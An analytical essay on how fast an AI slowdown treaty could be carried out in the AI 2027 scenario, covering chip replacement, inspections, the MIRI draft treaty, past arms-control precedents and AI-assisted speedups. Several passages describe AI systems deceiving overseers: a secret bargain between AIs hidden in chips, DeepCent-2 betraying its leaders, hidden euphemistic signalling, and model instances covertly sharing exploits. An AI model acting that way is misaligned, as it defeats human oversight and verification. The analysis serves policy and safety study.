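The November merger helps the United States replace two-thirds of its AI compute. In the scenario, the country has about 70% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain controls 50% of the world's total, so OpenBrain's sites hold 71% of American compute. The rest is in small clusters, runs critical services or is otherwise hard to collect. If OpenBrain replaced about 93% of its compute, the government could reach two-thirds without replacing any of the rest.

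Inspectors could confirm that the new chips run only Consensus-1, but they would struggle to discover that it also enforces the AI systems' secret bargain. So China could pass every inspection, conduct its own correctly, and still lose everything its leaders thought the treaty protected.

### Could the new chips be a significant minority by October?

Suppose each new chip replaces old chips with the same total computing power. If factories produce a fraction r of the installed stock every year, then after t months of deliveries:

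share replaced = r × t ÷ 12

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 and 20.2 million three months later, an increase of 26%. At that rate, a year's deliveries roughly equal the existing stock, so r is about 1. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

| Months of deliveries | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 17% |
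| 3 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 33% | 67% | 100% |

At r = 1, three months of deliveries would replace a quarter of the stock, which fits AI 2027's "significant minority". Replacing two-thirds would take eight months. The scenario's "several months" for the whole process is therefore reasonable only if finished chips start arriving as soon as the governments approve the treaty.

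The replacement chips wouldn't arrive that soon. Google took 15 months to design, build and install its first TPU, which was quick for a new chip. Even with a design ready, fabricating advanced chips takes 14 to 20 weeks, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group. Packaging and testing take about six more weeks, and installing the first chips might take another month.

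The next table counts from mid-July 2028 and uses r = 1. In its third row, factories add a security device to chips they already fabricated, so only packaging, testing and installation remain.

| Starting point | First chips installed | A quarter replaced | Two-thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No design, and work as fast as Google's | October 2029 | January 2030 | June 2030 |
| Finished design, ordinary fabrication | January 2029 | April 2029 | September 2029 |
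| Device added during packaging | End of September 2028 | End of December 2028 | End of May 2029 |
| Finished chips already arriving | July 2028 | October 2028 | March 2029 |

AI 2027's schedule matches the last row, but in the scenario the factories are still converting in August. Adding a device during packaging comes closest to a realistic version of the story. By the end of October, chips made this way would have replaced about 8% of the stock, too small a share to call a significant minority.

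The calculation assumes that the countries switch off an old chip whenever a new one of equal power arrives. If they kept all the old chips running, new chips would take two years instead of eight months to reach two-thirds of total compute. The countries could also switch old chips off faster than they replaced them. Once new chips had replaced a quarter of the stock, the countries could turn off most of the remaining old chips, keeping only half as much old compute as new. New chips would then provide two-thirds of the running compute, but both countries would have only 37.5% of their previous compute.

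If the two countries replace their chips in step, neither can go faster than the slower one. China's chip factories are less advanced, and if its r were 0.5, it would need six months of deliveries to replace a quarter of its stock and 16 months to replace two-thirds. The obvious remedy is to let the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's advanced AI chips supply both countries. The United States would then be sending China large numbers of excellent chips, but it might tolerate this because the chips can run only Consensus-1.

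### Upgrading the chips already in place

Retrofitting existing chips would remove most of the wait for the factories. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Getting newly made secure chips into use would take an estimated four years or so. Both periods would come after the basic technology was ready.

The speed of a retrofit depends mostly on how many technicians are available. Dean projects that the world will have about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If each chip had the computing power of three H100s and a typical rack held 72 chips, there would be about 460,000 racks. Crews would have to seal or modify around 3,400 racks a day to reach two-thirds of them in 90 days. That is a huge job, but it needs no new factory, and crews at different sites can work at the same time.

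The December 2027 order could give the United States a head start. If a manufacturer had prepared chips with FlexHEG-style devices before the order and they began arriving in April 2028, they would make up a third of the American stock by mid-October, even if nobody had removed an old chip. The government could then send them the treaty's rules as an update. This is the most believable way for such chips to become a significant minority by October, but China would need equivalent chips, and its experts would have to accept a device they hadn't helped to design.

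### Starting with inspectors instead

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja say they think there is no need to wait for better chips. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the data centres, question employees and read the companies' messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything.

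AI companies already collect most of this information. They keep logs of experiments to track their compute, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly as training data. Inspectors could therefore look up which jobs used the most compute and ask what they were for. This would let governments enforce fairly detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without human involvement or a ban on agents starting training runs.

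Inspectors would look for secret projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with what each country had declared. Chipmaking is concentrated enough for this to be practical. Scher estimates, with some uncertainty, that about three factories make all the main processor dies for AI chips.

One objection is that the inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, and foreign spies can bribe staff or hack the company. Even if they do leak, a government may be much less willing to hand over secrets than to tolerate some leaks. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it would probably be at least as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors read American companies' code. Choussat and Khoja accept that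 their plan depends on political will, and they expect a frightening enough event to create it.

The inspectors would also struggle to keep up with the AIs of 2028. In April, OpenBrain has almost half a million AI researchers working at 40 times human speed, which is as much work as 20 million people. No team of inspectors could read more than a tiny part of what they produce. Choussat and Khoja suggest having AI agents, including the company's own, search the records. At DeepCent, that could mean asking DeepCent-2 to look for evidence against itself. Their plan would work much better in 2026 or early 2027, when people still understand most of what the companies are doing.

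It is also hard to know how often to inspect. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that new abilities can appear unexpectedly, which makes audits difficult to schedule. Keeping inspectors permanently on site would reduce this problem, but they would still need to know which experiments were dangerous.

Enforcement inside China might be uneven even if Beijing wanted the agreement to work. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines how a different proposed AI treaty would fare there. Chinese regulators depend on the Communist Party, and local officials have reasons to protect companies that bring their region growth and prestige. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspection teams.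 The article also gives a more encouraging example, China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies. Foreign inspectors at DeepCent would need the central government's clear support.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published the most detailed draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. The treaty would place nearly all AI chips under monitoring and restrict research. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (basic calculations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models like the good ones from early 2025.

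Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but smaller clusters would usually have to move. The draft's appendix gives a schedule that starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP run | When monitoring starts |
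|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each one comes under monitoring at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few places, so monitoring would cover the great majority of them in the first ten days. The draft is slightly inconsistent about the rest. Its main text gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but its appendix leaves the small ones until the second year.

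Before the draft's Day 1, governments would need to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, train inspectors and prepare buildings for the chips that have to move. In AI 2027, both countries have worked on the technical side by December, but they have no agreed inspection force. Without one, they would probably need several weeks to get ready for Day 1.

Once the chips were in declared buildings, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, an online version of part of the agreement, lists methods including cameras, measurements of power and heat, and rerunning declared work. To rerun work, inspectors take a company's report of what its chips did and repeat a small piece of it on their own machines to see whether the results match. Scher also describes limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 64, for example,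 could still be used to answer users' questions, but it couldn't exchange updates quickly enough to join a large training run. He considers this research early, and better methods for training across slow connections could defeat the limits.

Scher and colleagues worry much more about hidden chips than Kokotajlo and colleagues do in AI 2027. They estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Someone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could complete a forbidden training run in under three hours. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't very worried about small secret data centres, because the big monitored ones can stay ahead of them. The MIRI draft would stop everyone from advancing, so the monitored data centres couldn't stay ahead, and the absolute number of hidden chips would matter more.

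Better algorithms are an even bigger problem for the draft. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, so a compute limit that is safe today becomes too loose unless research also stops. With a research multiplier of 20, like Safer-1's, a year's improvement would take about 18 days, until diminishing returns set in. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspectors would interview the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who can do it. Scher calls verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points.

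In the slowdown ending, AI systems do the research, so interviewing people wouldn't reveal much. The draft is meant for a time before such systems exist. According to the draft, once they exist, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive checks. By July 2028 the draft's chip registration would still be useful, but the rest would need rewriting.

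### How long past agreements took to carry out

Three past agreements show how quickly inspectors can start and how long the remaining work can take.

| Agreement | Signed or agreed | Inspectors at work | Main work finished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 July 1988 | May 1991 | 3 years and 5 months |
| Syria's chemical weapons | 14 September 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 4 January 2016 | 2 years and 4 months |
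| Final nuclear deal with Iran | 14 July 2015 | Already there | 16 January 2016 | 6 months |

The INF inspectors had to wait for both countries to ratify the treaty and for another month after it took effect. The two sides then destroyed 2,692 missiles in just under three years. They had detailed lists of the missiles and plenty of time, and each missile was far larger than a chip.

Syria went much faster at first. Inspectors reached Damascus 17 days after the framework agreement, and by the end of October 2013 Syria had wrecked its declared equipment for making chemical weapons and filling munitions. Safely disposing of the chemicals took much longer than wrecking the equipment. The last declared shipment left the country on 23 June 2014, more than four months late, and specialists destroyed the final batch in January 2016.

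Iran's nuclear deal is the best guide to a quick freeze on computing. Iran took about 13,000 uranium-enriching centrifuges out of service and put them in monitored storage, sent around 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. Most of this took three months from the start of formal work in October 2015. The inspectors already knew the sites. Iran kept the stored centrifuges, which made the step easier to accept but also easier to reverse after the United States left the deal.

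In all three cases, checking the declared items was easier than finding undeclared ones. The same would be true of chips. If 1% of the chips at a site broke the rules and inspectors tested n of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one would be:

chance of missing them all = 0.99ⁿ

With 300 tests, that chance is just under 5%, however large the site is. A small team could run them in a few days if the test were reliable. But testing at declared sites would not reveal a data centre that a government had left off its list. Syria's chemical weapons declaration turned out to be incomplete, and in 2017 international investigators concluded that its government had used sarin that April, more than a year after the last declared chemicals were gone.

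### A quick check and full assurance

If the two governments had prepared lists of sites and inspectors, they could verify a freeze at their largest data centres within one to four weeks. Without that preparation, two to three months seems more likely. Inspectors would confirm that the declared chips were off or doing approved work, while intelligence agencies looked for other large sites. Covering nearly all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents might take four to six months, a little longer than the MIRI draft allows.

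This partial check could make a temporary deal worthwhile, because a country would have trouble hiding enough compute to match what it had given up. The check would become less valuable as better algorithms made the hidden chips more useful. Full assurance requires secure devices in most chips. The 2025 estimates put their development at two to five years, followed by another year or two of retrofitting. Superhuman designers might develop the devices much sooner, but each government would then have to decide whether to trust a design that its own experts could no longer check.

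## What AI assistance and advance preparation could shorten

The governments in the historical cases had no superhuman advisers, and several had little time to prepare. In the slowdown ending, the US government gets AI advisers and starts contingency planning in August 2027, so it might act much faster than those cases suggest. AI would probably save a lot of time on analysis, drafting and software. It would do less to shorten delays caused by votes, notice periods, factories and distrust, but advance preparation could partly reduce them.

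### What AI does in the slowdown ending

By February 2028, OpenBrain's CEO consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine 400,000 copies thinking at 75 times human speed. The copies keep reports ready on the 100 questions they most expect, and can write a new report 100 times faster than the best human analysts. At that rate, analysis that would take those analysts three months would take less than a day.

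AI also does most of the intellectual work behind the new models. AI 2027 says this work would take hundreds of top researchers many years without AI. In May, AI systems phone every supplier to track parts. They also watch factory workers through cameras and tell them how to install each piece of equipment. By the summer, AI systems are steering the treaty talks.

In the scenario, factories convert about five times faster than they did in the Second World War. American industry then took nearly two years to reach full munitions output, and a fifth of that is a little under five months. That fits the scenario's timeline, where OpenBrain starts converting car factories in February and expects to make a million robots a month by mid-year. To support the factor of five, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the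 usual time. They take the claim with a "massive grain of salt" and say they are very uncertain about their estimate.

Most of this help comes too late for the first emergency decisions. In October 2027 OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is the one under suspicion. In November it has Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but which is still misaligned. Superhuman advice becomes available in February 2028, after the vote, the merger and the failed December talks. Officials could use older models for drafting in the autumn, but superhuman advisers could speed up mainly the treaty and the chip replacement.

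### Which parts of each stage would get faster

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would keep its own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Testing models and searching logs | Getting a warning to someone who will act on it |
| Decision | Preparing options and forecasts | Hearing both sides, bargaining and voting |
| Authorisation | Legal research and drafting | Court timetables, notice periods and consent |
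| Execution | Adapting software and scheduling deliveries | Making, moving and installing equipment |
| Verification | Comparing records and analysing measurements | Inspectors' access to sites, and each side's trust in the results |

Detection is already fast in the scenario because Agent-3 discovers the signs of sabotage. OpenBrain's leaders then do nothing until the leak, and better detection would not have changed that.

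AI might even slow authorisation down. A company fighting the November merger would also have good models, and its lawyers could use them to file more motions than any court now receives. Judges could use AI to read the motions but would still have to give each side time to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree who takes a day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*.

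How much AI could speed up production depends on the industry. In a car factory, much of the delay comes from planning, missing parts and inexperienced workers, and AI could reduce that delay. Chip factories already run day and night. AI might cut the time that chips spend waiting between machines, but each machine would still take as long as usual to do its work, so a fivefold gain looks much harder there.

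### Why the slow share matters most

Suppose an action takes time T without AI, and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster. If the steps happen one after another, then:

time with AI = T × ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Take an action that lasts nine months, with AI doing 60% of the work 50 times faster:

9 × (0.4 + 0.6 / 50) ≈ 3.7 months

AI shortens the work it can speed up to about three days, and the remaining 3.6 months are work it can't speed up. The table shows the result in months for other values.

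| Share that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 50 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Speeding up AI's share of the work from 50 times faster to instant hardly changes the total time, whereas raising that share from 60% to 80% nearly halves it. To turn nine months into one, AI would have to speed up at least 89% of the work, no matter how fast it did that part. By the same formula, the scenario's fivefold speedup in converting factories requires AI to speed up at least 80% of the conversion work. That is believable if most of the time is spent on planning and coordination, but too optimistic if it is spent on building and moving machines.

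AI could help more than the formula implies by reducing T itself. A very good adviser might find a shorter route, such as leasing data centres instead of buying them. Some of the waiting in past emergencies also came from officials not knowing what to do, and good advice could shorten that. But if the slow part is people deciding whether to give something up, a better plan may not hurry them much.

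### Faster work and slower results in 2026

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Under the formula, if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times faster would make the whole process 1.3 times faster. The remaining time might go to deciding what to build, testing it and preparing it for release. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity doesn't always mean more useful code.

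AI research shows a similar gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on one open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. But the institute also reports that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August 2026, although Anthropic's measurements suggested one.

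Evidence from government is older and more limited. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial and did not find good evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. The scenario's 2027 AI would save officials far more than 26 minutes a day, but they would still have to wait for each other. For example, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to produce its report. Safer-3 could write one in little more than a day, but the agencies involved would then have to agree on the report's recommendations.

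### Relying on an adviser that nobody can check

If leaders doubt the AI, checking its work will use up part of the time it saves. Suppose people would need three months to draft a treaty, and an AI drafts it in a day. If lawyers and engineers then spend six weeks checking the draft for traps, the government gets its treaty in about half the time it would have taken without AI.

OpenBrain faces this choice in April 2028, when it must decide whether Safer-4 is safe. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the safety case, the structured argument that the model can be trusted. Some of the staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be loyal in the story, but the staff could not have known that.

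China's leaders also distrust their AI, DeepCent-2, at first. It wins them over with good advice and what AI 2027 calls "mountains of convincing evidence" that it is trustworthy, and they don't discover its betrayal until around 2030. A long record of useful advice is weak evidence of loyalty if a disloyal adviser would have given the same advice until it was ready to betray them.

The White House is in a similar position. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that DeepCent-2 might make its secret offer through euphemisms hidden in public writing that Safer-4 understands but people don't. The President therefore has to rely on Safer-4's report of what the two systems agreed. The report is accurate, but a dishonest Safer-4 could have given him a false one.

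A second model could check the first if the two were independent, but copies of the same model may not be. The Institute for Progress describes separate instances of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be isolated during training and testing but found ways to exchange messages and share software exploits. Models from rival companies would be better checkers, but the November merger shuts down the main American projects that could supply them. The President could also consult Safer-2, whose reasoning people can read. Its advice would be worse than Safer-4's, though perhaps good enough for many decisions.

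### What officials could do before the emergency

Preparation can reduce the part that AI leaves untouched. If officials finish a share q of the slow work in advance, the formula becomes:

time after the trigger = T × ((1 − p − q) + p / s)

In the nine-month example, preparing 20% of the work in advance cuts the wait from 3.7 months to 1.9 months. Making the AI infinitely fast instead would save about three days.

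Past governments sometimes prepared too, as US officials did before the bank rescues of 1933 and 2008. The fastest historical cases therefore already reflect some of the time saved by preparation, so subtracting the full saving from them would count part of it twice.

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, AI workers asked for preparation of this kind. Nolan reported that they wanted tools for slowing AI development if it ever becomes necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories said the necessary tools were not yet available.

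Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities now so that safety work could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed first giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian countries.

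He wanted companies to begin voluntarily because laws take time, but acknowledged that some coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law is one likely obstacle. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could get around it, but the government would need to start preparing the agreement months before the emergency.

The Institute for Progress is less sure that a slowdown will be needed. It proposes that the government and the companies agree in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous and what should happen if a company does that research. The company would then move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that the institute's preferred strategy would be "impossible to implement" without preparation now.

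The table sorts the main ideas by the stage they would shorten.

| Preparation | Stage | Known position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Notice | OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, with limited access |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Notice | A proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act |
| Agreed danger thresholds and responses | Decision | Companies have their own frameworks, but no joint guidelines for runaway AI research |
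| Drafted orders and contracts | Authorisation | None published for an AI emergency |
| Fast shutdown systems | Execution | OpenAI's Control Room |
| A data centre secure against major states | Execution | A proposal, at $37–50 million for a small demonstration |
| Standing US–Chinese inspection teams | Verification | None announced |
| Exercises with mock agreements | Verification | A proposal |

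Embedded evaluators would probably help most in October 2027. They could have told officials about Agent-4 without a leak and tested it before the vote. OpenBrain would also have saved much of the two weeks it might need to recruit and vet outsiders. But without access to the company's internal messages, the evaluators might have missed the safety team's memo.

A 72-hour reporting rule would be a large improvement on the 84 days that passed before the Australian government heard about the Medicare incident. But according to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which its internal models hacked other companies.

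Someone in government must also be able to understand the reports. The institute wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The centre would place staff inside the companies and have direct contact with a senior official, so a warning could reach the White House within a day. The government already has a 30-day early access programme for new models, but a model like Agent-4 could do damage inside the company before anyone planned to release it.

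The institute proposes a verification contest in which each team runs AI work on a small group of chips under a mock agreement. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. If the United States and China had run such a contest together, their diplomats might have arrived at the June 2028 summit with tests that both sides had already tried to break. Preparing inspectors and site lists in advance could also cut a month or more from the time needed to confirm a freeze at the largest data centres.

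Project Vela is a good precedent for building the equipment early. The US defence research agency began it in 1959 to detect nuclear explosions, and its first satellites went up in October 1963, about a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification. The institute suggests that the United States and China could use their new AI dialogue to discuss which methods each would accept, but by late November the two countries had announced no such work.

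Most of these measures prepare people to carry out a decision that leaders may still refuse to make. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected the September call to slow down and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He presented five of them as a minimum, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Congress would still have to turn the principles into law.

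### The danger of powers kept ready

A President can use a standing emergency power when there is no real emergency, or keep using it long after one has passed. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. An AI emergency would be easier to prolong than most, because it would be hard to prove that the danger was over.

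The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials might use such a power against a company they dislike. If officials could have stopped Anthropic's training runs, they would have had a much stronger threat than the supply-chain label. During the dispute, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

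Amodei nevertheless wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He would base it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Such an agency would shorten the authorisation stage a lot, because it would already have its legal power when the warning came. It would also give the government that punished his company a new way to punish it.

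Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* objected that the government was classifying the details of its voluntary testing scheme. If the thresholds are secret, researchers without clearances might not know whether the scheme covers the model they are training. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the criticism that Executive Order 14409 has the same people set standards and check models against them. Without outside experts, both mistakes and abuses could go unnoticed.

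AI 2027 describes this danger. The Oversight Committee controls superintelligence within a year of its creation, and Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether its members eventually give up that power or use it to end democracy.

The Institute for Progress says that new measures should not create a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse. One way to avoid this would be to let the government pause a particular training run for 30 days after independent experts confirm that the run has crossed a published threshold. A court could review the order during the pause, and only Congress could extend the pause. Finding the experts and getting their answer might take several days, so requiring their confirmation would use up some of the time that the power to pause saves.

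Thirty days would be enough for OpenBrain to question Agent-4 and start training Safer-1. It would not help with the November merger, because the President would need to control other companies' property for much longer. Congress would have more trouble writing limits into that longer-lasting power, and a President would have more to gain from abusing it.
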